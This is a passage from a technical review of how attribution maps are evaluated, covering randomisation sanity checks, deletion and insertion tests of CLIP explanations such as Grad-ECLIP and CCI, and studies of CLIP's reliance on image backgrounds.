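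Researchers who know every rule behind a class score can trace the score back to the pixels. If a rule requires two patterns, both receive full credit, but if either is enough, the patterns present share the credit. The researchers then compare each method's map with this result, using a metric that accounts for the size and sign of each contribution.

| Method | Signed correctness | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
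| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Gradient × input | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| RISE | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.16 |

Across the 14 methods tested, deletion scores differed by at most 0.05, while signed correctness ranged from 0.41 to 0.94. RISE matched Integrated Gradients on deletion but scored less than half as high on correctness. Part of this gap comes from the scale of the maps. Brandt and colleagues noticed that RISE's maps seemed to be offset, and adding a constant to every pixel of a map lowers its correctness score without changing the pixel ranking that deletion uses.

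Grad-CAM again highlighted every copy of a pattern, even where the later layers ignore it. One class depended only on the absence of certain patterns, and no method explained it fully. Trained networks can also rely on absence, such as the blank gap at the top of a handwritten 4.

The network must use the rules because it contains nothing else. The definition of a contribution is still a choice, as it was for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. When two patterns are both required, one convention gives each full credit, whereas the Shapley value would split the credit between them. For patterns that support the class, Brandt and colleagues also multiply each pixel's influence by its brightness, much as gradient × input does. This helps explain why gradient × input and Integrated Gradients ranked highest.

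Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up realism to get ground truth. A trained network has millions of weights, and its features overlap in ways no short rule describes. The errors Brandt and colleagues found are more informative than the ranking, because Grad-CAM's insensitivity to position follows from its formula and would affect any network in which position matters.

### Randomising the weights

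The best-known sanity check requires no special images or networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact.

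A related test uses a new network trained on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of those labels. This network does no better than guessing on new images. If its attribution maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps do not reflect how images relate to their labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed clearly in both tests. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together, hardly changed no matter how many layers had random weights. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

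For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, Adebayo and colleagues got different results depending on whether they kept the signs of the scores when comparing maps. Randomising the network's top layers scrambled the signs, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. When they used absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the structure of the image stays visible in the map. Someone who looks only at a heatmap of absolute values could therefore mistake a map from a randomised network for a genuine explanation.

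### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make a saliency method fail a test that compares its maps for a trained and a random network. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a trained network should respond to it and a random network probably will too. The two maps can then look alike because both correctly highlight the digit.

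They express this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. To isolate the effect of the network on the map, one has to compare maps over a range of tasks $t$. If $S(x; M)$ is the map of network $M$ for image $x$, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is the random one, the effect is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \left( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \right) \Pr(t \mid x)$$

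Adebayo and colleagues used only ordinary tasks, where the relevant object is usually the main thing in the picture. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks where a trained network should rely on a different part of the image. In one, each image contains a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network was trained to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. In another task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label.

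Guided Backprop passed on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the digit for one network and the added shape for the other. For the pairs of photographs, the trained network's map concentrated on the espresso, while a random network's map covered both pictures. The plain gradient behaved the same way, so the test is no reason to prefer either method.

This evidence is also limited because Yona and Greenfeld judged the results by looking at example maps, and the network for paired photographs was only about 77% accurate. Passing on one task does not cancel a failure on another. If Guided Backprop gives nearly the same map for a trained and a ruined ImageNet classifier, it is of little use for finding faults in that classifier.

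They also conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. It checks whether maps change, but not how, so a program that returned new random noise for every network would pass.

When a test randomises layers from the top down, the lower layers still detect the same edges and textures until it reaches them, so even a faithful map may keep some of its original appearance. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) critiques this version of the test.

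A better test compares two networks trained on the same images for different purposes, as in BAM and the task with digits and shapes. Both networks work, and the test specifies which region should gain attribution and which should lose it. An attribution method that produced random noise would fail, because on average it would favour neither region.

The evidence against Guided Backprop looks less clear in these tests. It did badly on BAM, where the dog's outline stayed visible in its maps whether or not the dog mattered. In CLEVR-XAI, about four fifths of the attribution it gave to objects fell on the one the question asked about, which an edge detector could not achieve. Arras and colleagues contrast this with the randomisation results, which favoured Grad-CAM, the least accurate method in their own test. They suspect that randomising a network takes the test too far from the prediction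 the map is meant to explain. But their Grad-CAM result comes from a network that treats positions differently, and it may not hold for an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

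## Zero-shot tests of CLIP explanations on ImageNet and MS COCO

CLIP compares an image with the texts it is given, so a test of a CLIP explanation needs a text to explain and other texts to compare it with. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran deletion and insertion tests of this kind in *Grad-ECLIP*, using ImageNet class names and MS COCO captions. Later papers have reused their procedure, and apparently their scores for older methods, so the details of this test affect several published rankings.

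### How Grad-ECLIP scores patches and words

In CLIP's vision transformer, a special class token gathers information from the patches, and only this token becomes the image embedding. In the last attention layer, the token receives a weighted sum over the patches, $o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is a vector describing patch $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight. Grad-ECLIP gives each patch the score

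$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \lambda_i \sum_c \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c} \, v_{ic} \right)$$

Here $S$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the text, and $c$ indexes the vector components. The derivative measures how much each component of $o$ raises the similarity. CLIP's attention weights concentrate on too few patches to give good heatmaps, so Zhao and colleagues replaced $\alpha_i$ with a looser weight $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1, based on how well the patch matches the class token. The same calculation in the text encoder gives a score for each word.

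### The procedure

The ImageNet test uses all 50,000 validation images and a CLIP model with patches 16 pixels wide (ViT-B/16). It has five steps:

1. Choose the text to explain, which is either the name of the true class or the name of the class CLIP predicts.
2. Compute the heatmap for the match between the image and this text, and sort the pixels by score.
3. For deletion, replace the top 0.5% of pixels with random values. For insertion, start from an empty image and restore the top 0.5%.
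4. Compare the altered image with all 1,000 class names, and record whether the true class comes first (top-1) or among the first five (top-5).
5. Continue with the next 0.5% until 100 steps are complete.

The deletion score is the average accuracy over the 100 steps of deletion, and the insertion score is the same average for insertion. Insertion minus deletion, or IMD, combines them:

$$\mathrm{IMD} = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{n=1}^{100} \left( \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ins}}^{(n)} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{del}}^{(n)} \right)$$

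A higher IMD is better. If CLIP labels an image correctly for the first 20 deletion steps and wrongly after that, the image counts as 0.20 in the deletion average.

### Accuracy instead of probability

Petsiuk and colleagues tracked the probability of a class. Unlike that probability, accuracy does not depend on the model's confidence, because multiplying all the similarities by the same positive number leaves the top class unchanged. This removes the bias Nourelahi and colleagues found when they compared networks of different confidence. But accuracy misses any loss of evidence too small to change the top class.

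The heatmap explains the similarity to one text, whereas accuracy depends on all the candidates. Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a husky the following similarities:

| Image | "husky" | "malamute" | CLIP's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.30 | 0.28 | husky |
| Legs removed | 0.25 | 0.22 | husky |
| Face removed | 0.28 | 0.29 | malamute |

Removing the legs lowers the similarity to "husky" by 0.05, and removing the face lowers it by 0.02, so a map faithful to the similarity ranks the legs first. The test favours a map that ranks the face first, because only removing the face changes the predicted class. If the candidates were "husky" and "car", neither removal would change the prediction. ImageNet's classes include many dog breeds, so the test gives a lot of weight to details that separate similar classes.

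### Only half the image changes

Altering 0.5% of the pixels at each of 100 steps changes only half the image, so the scores are not comparable with areas under complete curves. For example, if accuracy falls to zero before the halfway point and stays there, its average over the first half is twice its average over the whole range.

Stopping halfway also changes the score expected by chance. An image keeps at least half its original pixels throughout deletion but never has more than half during insertion, so a random order should score lower during insertion than during deletion and get a negative IMD. In the complete test of Blücher and colleagues, a random map averages zero. The tables in *Grad-ECLIP* don't include a random order, so a method with a negative IMD may still be better than chance.

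### True label or predicted label

Grad-ECLIP scored 0.246 on deletion and 0.384 on insertion with the true label, and slightly worse on both with the predicted label, at 0.254 and 0.367. The two labels are the same text on images that CLIP classifies correctly, so the difference comes from the images it misclassifies.

The scoring explains at least part of this, because both versions measure accuracy against the true class. If CLIP answers "computer keyboard" for the photograph labelled "desk", deleting the keyboard may change the answer to "desk", so accuracy rises and a faithful map gets a worse deletion score. Generating the map for the true label avoids this penalty, but the map then explains an answer that CLIP did not give.

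### Results on ImageNet

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) used this procedure to test a newer method, CCI. The table gives top-1 results with the true label as the prompt. Raw attention shows the last layer's attention weights. GAME combines attention with gradients, MaskCLIP and CLIPSurgery compare each image patch with the text, and M2IB searches for a compressed version of CLIP's features that still matches the text. IMD is calculated from the unrounded scores.

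| Method | Deletion | Insertion | IMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | -0.134 |
| Attention rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | -0.128 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | -0.074 |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | -0.028 |
| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.072 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 | 0.237 |

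Grad-ECLIP's lead over the older methods comes mainly from deletion, since it is level with CLIPSurgery on insertion. Zhao and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the deletion and IMD results, but they calculated them by pairing the two curves step by step. Neighbouring steps differ in only 0.5% of the pixels, so the 100 pairs are far from independent, and the p-values don't measure how much the result would vary with other images, although that variation is small with 50,000 images. The test also doesn't address whether the ranking would hold with a different replacement value, which is the larger uncertainty.

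### Why CLIPSurgery fails on deletion

CLIPSurgery gives nearly the same high score to every part of the object. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is enough to do well on the insertion test, because restoring almost any part of the object brings back evidence for the class. To do well on the deletion test, a map must rank the most important pixels first, and nearly uniform scores do not identify them.

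The same flatness helps in some localisation tests. Zhao and colleagues compared the maps with the object masks of ImageNet-S:

| Method | Pointing game | Energy in mask | Pixel accuracy | Average precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.185 | 0.315 | 0.546 | 0.405 | 0.125 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.404 | 0.141 | 0.718 | 0.456 | 0.248 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.576 | 0.398 | 0.755 | 0.461 | 0.347 |
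| Grad-ECLIP | 0.890 | 0.600 | 0.706 | 0.566 | 0.287 |

CLIPSurgery has the best pixel accuracy and IoU because it highlights the whole object. However, its highest-scoring pixel falls outside the object in 42% of images, and deleting such background pixels first would keep CLIP's classification accuracy high. Zhao and colleagues do not treat any of these localisation scores as a measure of faithfulness.

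### CCI: hiding groups of similar patches

CCI starts from CLIP's own embeddings of the patches. It sorts them into $K$ clusters of similar patches, so that one cluster might cover a bird and another the water around it. It then hides one cluster at a time by setting the attention to its patches to zero in every layer. If the similarity between image and text is $s$ with all patches visible and $s_k$ with cluster $k$ hidden, every patch in the cluster gets the score

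$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

The formula can rank clusters incorrectly when hiding one raises the similarity. For example, if two clusters have differences of 0.02 and -0.03, dividing each by their sum of -0.01 gives scores of -2 and 3. The second cluster then ranks first, even though it lowered the similarity to the text. Agarwal and colleagues do not discuss this case.

CCI's maps also cast doubt on the idea that flat scores alone explain CLIPSurgery's failure on deletion. ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 patches. With seven clusters, as in one of Agarwal and colleagues' illustrations, an average cluster has 28 patches with identical scores, about 14% of the image. Any ordering within a cluster can come only from enlarging the map to full size, yet CCI has the best deletion score in the table. The shape of the removed region may matter too, since Song and colleagues found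 that removing one compact block did far more damage than removing scattered pixels.

### Whether the scores are comparable

Agarwal and colleagues seem to have copied the older methods' scores from Zhao and colleagues, since all of them match to the last reported digit on both ImageNet and COCO. A new run would be unlikely to reproduce them exactly, because deletion fills the removed pixels with random values.

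Both descriptions of the test specify random values for deletion, a blank image for insertion and 100 steps of about 0.5%, but neither gives the distribution of the random values or the colour of the blank image, which could be black or the dataset's average colour. Such choices changed the rankings in Picard and colleagues' experiments. CCI's lead on ImageNet is large enough that a minor mismatch in these settings probably would not reverse it, but the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

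*Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models* (Imran and Lee, 2025) has a more serious version of this problem. It extends Grad-ECLIP with a module that relates image regions to one another. The resulting method, MMEL, scored 0.235 on deletion and 0.383 on insertion on ImageNet. The paper's scores for the older methods also match those of Zhao and colleagues, although Imran and Lee state that they used ViT-B/32, whose patches are twice as wide as those in Zhao and colleagues' model. If they did, the paper compares explanations of two different models.

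Imran and Lee also write that MMEL's deletion score is 17.2% lower than Grad-ECLIP's and its insertion score 21.5% higher. But in their own results for the true label, MMEL's top-1 deletion score is only about 5% lower, and its insertion score is slightly worse. They chose MMEL's settings based on how well its explanations scored on validation data, which gives MMEL a further advantage.

### Methods that mask, tested by masking

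CCI and the deletion test both measure the effect of removing part of the image. The test first removes the cluster whose absence lowers the similarity most, so CCI has in effect already measured the start of the deletion curve. Gradient methods have to estimate that effect from the intact image.

The advantage is only partial. CCI blocks attention to patches, much as Jain and colleagues dropped them, whereas the deletion test replaces pixels with noise. CCI also measures similarity to one text, while the test measures accuracy among 1,000 texts. If contribution means the effect of removing something, measuring that effect directly is sensible. Still, a good deletion score is less independent evidence for CCI than for Grad-ECLIP.

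Comparing CCI with other masking methods would help separate the benefit of its clusters from the benefit of masking in general. Zhao and colleagues left such methods out of their tables, partly because they are slow. RISE took 6.2 seconds per image, compared with 0.0165 seconds for Grad-ECLIP, and would need about 87 hours on their GPU to produce maps for the whole validation set. Agarwal and colleagues list RISE among their baselines but report no scores for it in their tables.

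Methods that search for the best order of regions are much closer to the test. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, describe a common version. Let $U$ be the set of all regions in an image, and let $G(X)$ be the model's output when only the regions in $X$ are visible. A greedy search starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that most increases

$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U \setminus X)$$

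After each addition, $G(X)$ is the height of the insertion curve and $G(U \setminus X)$ is the height of the deletion curve. $F$ is therefore the insertion height minus the deletion height, plus the constant $G(U)$. If the test and the search use the same output and replacement values, the search builds its map by optimising the test score.

The search may not find the best order. The standard guarantee for greedy search assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a region never adds more to $F$ when more of the other regions are already visible. Gu and colleagues prove that $F$ cannot have this property, except in the trivial case where each region always adds the same amount. By definition, $F$ gives a region the same gain whether it is added first or last, so if the gain could never grow in between, it would have to stay constant.

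A greedy search over 50 regions must score 1,275 candidate sets, because it rescores every remaining region after each choice. PhaseWin rescores all the remaining regions only at the start of each phase, then discards the weakest and compares the best of the rest in a small group. On ImageNet with two CLIP models, among other tasks, it scored almost as well as the full search and better than every method that does not search. Its lead over those methods is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the search optimises the measure used to compare them.

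Insertion and deletion can also rank search methods differently. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) tests ways of choosing the first few regions of a greedy search. The two measures agreed less on CLIP RN101, which has a convolutional image encoder, than on the vision transformers. The paper suggests that RN101 can match an image to its text from any of many broad regions, so insertion is easy whichever comes first. Starting with a larger set of regions improved deletion throughout, but a rival method still had the best insertion score on one of three groups of images, a disagreement that a single IMD value would hide.

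These results do not cover SigLIP, a family of models similar to CLIP but trained with a different objective. Agarwal and colleagues show CCI heatmaps for a SigLIP model and find them coherent, but give no deletion or insertion scores for it.

### Removing pixels in COCO retrieval

On MS COCO, the text to explain is a caption. Zhao and colleagues altered the image in the order given by the caption's heatmap and measured how often CLIP still found the image for a caption (image retrieval) and a caption for the image (text retrieval). The table gives Recall@1 averaged over the 100 steps.

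| Method | Deletion, image retrieval | Deletion, text retrieval | Insertion, image retrieval | Insertion, text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.172 | 0.216 | 0.103 | 0.115 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.179 | 0.238 | 0.142 | 0.177 |
| GAME | 0.171 | 0.198 | 0.154 | 0.210 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.132 | 0.152 | 0.142 | 0.189 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.125 | 0.155 | 0.158 | 0.206 |
| CCI | 0.065 | 0.068 | 0.181 | 0.222 |

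Grad-ECLIP's advantage over the other older methods is smaller on MS COCO than on ImageNet. MaskCLIP is slightly better than Grad-ECLIP on deletion in text retrieval, and GAME is slightly better on insertion. Grad-ECLIP still has the highest IMD of the older methods in both directions, at 0.033 for image retrieval and 0.051 for text retrieval, compared with 0.116 and 0.155 for CCI. CLIPSurgery, second among the older methods on ImageNet, has a negative IMD in both directions. One possible reason is that captions describe whole scenes, so a map that fills in one object leaves out much of what matches the text.

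In image retrieval, Recall@5 under deletion is 2.0 to 2.2 times Recall@1 for every older method, but only 1.6 times for CCI. If recall collapsed within the first few steps, most of CCI's score would come from nearly intact images, which could lower the ratio. A difference in setup could also lower it. For example, an altered image is easier to find if the images it competes with are altered too. Because the older scores appear to be copied, CCI's lead on COCO is less certain than its lead on ImageNet.

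Some COCO captions fit an image but aren't labelled as matches for it. This affects the results for every method here, because recall also falls when a small change to the image makes CLIP switch from a labelled caption to an unlabelled one that also fits.

### Removing words and concepts

The word test applies the same procedure to the caption. It deletes or inserts one word at a time in order of word score, for five steps, and measures retrieval after each step. In *Grad-ECLIP*'s example caption, "A dog is playing with frisbee", five deletions leave one word. Insertion might start with "dog", followed by "dog frisbee".

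| Method | Deletion, image retrieval | Deletion, text retrieval | Insertion, image retrieval | Insertion, text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.284 | 0.492 | 0.007 | 0.033 |
| Attention rollout | 0.122 | 0.239 | 0.105 | 0.207 |
| GAME | 0.108 | 0.208 | 0.115 | 0.230 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.129 | 0.254 |

Raw attention does very badly, so the test can detect a poor ranking of words. The differences among the other three are modest, and MMEL's reported scores are within 0.002 of Grad-ECLIP's. Grad-ECLIP's lead over GAME also depends on how many layers of the text encoder it uses. Zhao and colleagues summed the word scores from the last eight layers because that gave the best result on the same COCO data. With only the last layer, Grad-ECLIP's IMD is below GAME's in both directions.

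A simple rule could probably do well on this test without any information about CLIP. It might just rank words using a list of concrete words, since nouns such as "dog" and "frisbee" identify a photograph better than "a" or "with". Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-ECLIP also gives concrete words higher scores on average. They did not test such a list, so the results don't show how much of the score requires an explanation of CLIP. Deleting words also produces broken sentences, which may differ from the text encoder's training data as much as noisy images differ from the image encoder's.

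*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) removes concepts instead of pixels or words, which avoids unnatural inputs. Its method, EZPC, rebuilds CLIP's score for a class as a sum of contributions from concepts. The test subtracts the largest contributions and measures how far the sum falls. But the fall always equals the amount subtracted, so removing a concept that contributes 0.5 lowers the sum by 0.5. The result shows how concentrated an explanation is on a few concepts. It doesn't show whether CLIP itself uses those concepts, which depends on how closely the sum reproduces CLIP's behaviour.

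### Which network the map describes

To make its heatmaps, Grad-ECLIP changes the network. CLIP's attention layers have several heads, which each compute their own attention weights. Grad-ECLIP merges them into one head in the layers it explains, without retraining. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, object that the maps therefore explain a different and much worse model. They compared the matching scores of two images and their captions before and after merging the heads in the last layer of the image encoder:

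| Pair | Original CLIP | Single-head version |
|---|---|---|
| Image A, caption A | 29.10 | 17.55 |
| Image B, caption B | 35.06 | 17.50 |
| Image B, caption A | 16.26 | 22.53 |
| Image A, caption B | 14.11 | 15.71 |

The altered network gives its highest score to a wrong pair, yet its heatmaps for the correct pairs look good. Cui and Fan trace this to the formula. Because $o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, the sum over $c$ in Grad-ECLIP's score is the derivative of the similarity with respect to the attention weight $\alpha_i$, which measures how much the similarity would rise if the patch's attention weight increased. Multiplying this derivative by $\alpha_i$ would estimate what the patch contributes now, but Grad-ECLIP multiplies it by $\lambda_i$. A patch with almost no attention weight can then get a high score because increasing that weight would raise the similarity.

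Grad-ECLIP's replacement for the attention weights can reverse the order of two patches. In an example from Cui and Fan, the class token has the query vector $(1, 0)$, and two patches have the key vectors $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(1.414, 1.414)$. Their dot products with the query are 0.8 and 1.414, so the second patch gets more attention. Grad-ECLIP first scales the vectors to length 1, which changes the products to 0.8 and 0.71, so the first patch gets the higher weight.

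Cui and Fan have an interest in the matter, since reviewers had repeatedly asked them to compare their own methods with Grad-ECLIP, but their argument about the formula holds regardless. The argument does not invalidate Grad-ECLIP's deletion results if the accuracies come from the unmodified CLIP, because Grad-ECLIP's pixel ranking then predicts damage to the real model better than the older methods' rankings do. But it suggests that a map showing where CLIP ought to look for the named object will score highly in this test on most photographs, even if CLIP also used something else.

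When Zhao and colleagues kept the separate heads, the heatmaps highlighted some of the object's surroundings as well as the object. They preferred the single head because its heatmaps concentrate on the object named in the text. If the original CLIP does use those surroundings, the single-head heatmaps leave out part of the evidence it uses.

### A user study

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the heatmaps help people predict CLIP's behaviour. They showed 34 participants an image with two captions and asked which caption CLIP would score higher. Each participant judged five images without heatmaps and then five with them. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0%.

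The gain is about 0.6 of an image per person, and the reported p-value of 0.032 fits a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Participants always saw the images with heatmaps second, after seeing examples of CLIP's scores and practising on five images, so some of the improvement may be learning. The heatmaps also stayed visible while people answered, whereas Colin and colleagues removed them to test what people had learned about the model. The study included no other kind of heatmap. Nguyen and colleagues found that a map unrelated to the classifier helped people about as much as Grad-CAM did, so crediting the gain to Grad-ECLIP's information about CLIP would require a similar comparison.

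## Tests of background reliance and of image-word pairs in CLIP

CLIP may label a polar bear correctly because of the bear or because of the snow around it. Researchers have studied this by comparing CLIP's accuracy on usual and unusual backgrounds, and more recently by using attribution maps to sort its errors by cause. Newer attribution methods score pairs of words and image regions, and these scores need separate tests.

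### Accuracy on usual and unusual backgrounds

CounterAnimals is a dataset of animal photographs sorted by background, described in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected photographs of ImageNet animals from the nature site iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then measured the accuracy of one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the LAION-400M dataset, on each animal and background, and kept 45 classes in which accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each class, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group (7,174 photographs across all classes) and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group (5,926). For example, the model's accuracy on polar bears was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass.

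Over the whole dataset, this model's accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy group to 37.0% on the hard group. Some of that drop comes from selection, because the groups are defined as the ones where this model did best and worst. The drops for other models are a fairer estimate. Accuracy fell by 16.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and by 15.4 points for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues interpret the drops as reliance on backgrounds, and so does *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations.

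A drop in accuracy does not show that the background caused the errors, because the two groups contain different photographs. A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree may be half hidden by branches. CLIP could therefore do worse on vultures in trees even if it ignored the background. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the flamingos in the two groups also differ in pose. A correct answer can also mislead, as in one of their examples, where CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a small diving bird, by the water around it.

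Tests that keep the animal fixed give better evidence of background reliance. The Waterbirds dataset pastes the same cut-out birds onto different scenes. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that OpenAI's CLIP classified 88.3% of the waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise only to a background region that tends to accompany loggerhead turtles, and the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/32 on that class fell from 84.6% to 30.8%. The noise also makes the image unfamiliar, which may account for some of the drop, so the Waterbirds result is easier to interpret. These results show that CLIP uses backgrounds, but not how much of the CounterAnimals gap backgrounds explain.

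Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, removed the backgrounds from both groups. They outlined the objects with a segmentation model, painted everything else grey and cropped the image to the animal. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between the groups shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained without any background. They used the true label to help choose among the outlined objects, which could have influenced this result, but a version that did not use the label gave a gap of 8.8 points. The background may not account for all of the reduction, since cropping also makes distant animals larger.

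Rubinstein and colleagues also report that the gap fell only slightly with AlphaCLIP, from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This result is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP receives the outline as an extra input and still processes the background.

### Sorting CLIP's errors by cause

In November 2025, Agarwal and colleagues tried to establish the cause of each error with CCI, their method of hiding clusters of similar patches. They applied it to a CLIP ViT-B/16 in four steps:

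1. Compute the CCI heatmap for the class that CLIP wrongly predicted.
2. Outline the foreground with GroundedSAM, a segmentation program that takes a text prompt.
3. Compute the heatmap's IoU with the foreground and with the background, and classify the error as foreground-driven or background-driven.
4. For foreground-driven errors, ask the language model GPT-4o whether the predicted and true classes look alike. If they do, as with a jaguar labelled "cheetah", the error counts as a fine-grained confusion.

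CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the errors in the easy group (2.0% of all easy images) and 7.26% in the hard group (3.4% of all hard images). They therefore account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the groups. Across all of CounterAnimals, 60.4% of the errors were fine-grained confusions.

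About a third of the errors fit neither category, for example because CLIP responded to another object in the foreground. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but much worse with ambiguous class names and with writing in the image.

The procedure can miss errors that the background causes. Suppose snow adds 0.04 to the similarity between a photograph of a polar bear and the text "polar bear". On snow, "polar bear" scores 0.30 and "brown bear" 0.28, so CLIP is right. On grass, "polar bear" drops to 0.26 and CLIP answers "brown bear". The heatmap for "brown bear" highlights the animal and cannot show the effect of the missing snow, so the procedure counts the error as a foreground-driven, fine-grained confusion. This may be why removing backgrounds closed 6.5 points of the gap for Rubinstein and colleagues, compared with the 1.4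 points here, although the two studies used different CLIP models.

Whether an error counts as background-driven also depends on how foreground is defined. Agarwal and colleagues prompted GroundedSAM with the class name and the words "foreground objects" so that distracting objects would count as foreground. But in CounterAnimals, some of those objects are the unusual background. In the original study, for example, accuracy on photos of dung beetles was 56.9% when the beetles were on earth and 17.0% when they were on a person's hand. If GroundedSAM includes the hand in the foreground, an error caused by the hand would not count as background-driven.

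IoU can tip mixed cases the same way. Take an object that fills 20% of the image and a heatmap that highlights half of it, plus twice as much background. The highlighted region covers 30% of the image, 10% on the object and 20% off it:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{object}} = \frac{10}{30 + 20 - 10} = 0.25, \qquad \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{background}} = \frac{20}{30 + 80 - 20} \approx 0.22$$

If the larger value determines the category, this error counts as foreground-driven even though two thirds of the highlighted area is background. Measuring the share of the heatmap's total score that falls inside the object would avoid this problem.

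The masks seem reliable on ordinary photographs, where their average IoU with the ImageNet-S masks was 0.93. GPT-4o's judgements are less specific because it received only the two class names, not the image. A jaguar labelled "cheetah" therefore counts as a fine-grained confusion whatever the photograph looks like. All the categories also depend on CCI, and its good deletion scores do not guarantee that it finds the cause of an individual error.

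### COVAR: the same objects on 20 backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues built a second dataset, COVAR, to vary the background while keeping the object. They chose 33 ImageNet classes, from "zebra" to "dishwasher", and 50 photographs of each. The image-editing model Emu2 then placed every object in 20 settings, such as a snowy landscape, a living room and a calm ocean, giving 33 × 50 × 20 = 33,000 images. Each of these has 11 altered versions: four at other scales, two from new viewpoints, two flipped, and one each rotated, shifted and cropped. The full dataset has 33,000 × 12 = 396,000 images.

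CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the 33,000 images with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. The drop varied by class, from little or nothing for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes to more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. Some of this variation is specific to the model, since the drop for barn spiders was about 20% with ViT-B/16 and 80% with ViT-B/32.

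The table gives results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 in percent. The last two columns are shares of the errors.

| Images | Accuracy | Background-driven | Fine-grained confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2 | 15.6 | 43.7 |
| Also cropped | 54.8 | 13.1 | 48.0 |
| Also flipped vertically | 35.2 | 14.2 | 37.9 |
| Also from a new viewpoint | 26.1 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Also at another scale | 25.0 | 33.9 | 23.7 |

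Agarwal and colleagues write that fine-grained confusion is the main source of error throughout, but that background-driven errors are more common for this CLIP model when the scale changes. They also take the steady share of errors driven by the background under new viewpoints as a sign that reliance on the background did not grow. However, background-driven errors rose from 7.5% to 12.4% of all images because CLIP made many more errors overall.

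The scale images make the object smaller by painting more scenery around it, on canvases up to eight times as large. If that factor applies to the width, an object that once filled the picture is only 28 pixels wide at CLIP's resolution, less than two patches. CLIP may then respond to the background because the image shows so little detail of the object. Some answers counted as background-driven errors may also be reasonable, since ImageNet has scene classes such as "seashore", which fits an image of a tiny hermit crab on a long beach.

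Artefacts of editing could also lower accuracy, since Emu2 may have altered the object despite instructions to leave it intact. The average drop of 23.78 points compares edited images with untouched photographs, so it includes any damage from the editing as well as the effect of the background. Comparing COVAR's edited images with each other would largely remove this problem. If CLIP recognises edited elephants on a savanna but not in a living room, the editing alone is unlikely to be the reason. Some combinations, such as a suspension bridge in a living room, are so strange that accuracy on them is weak evidence of how CLIP behaves on real photographs.

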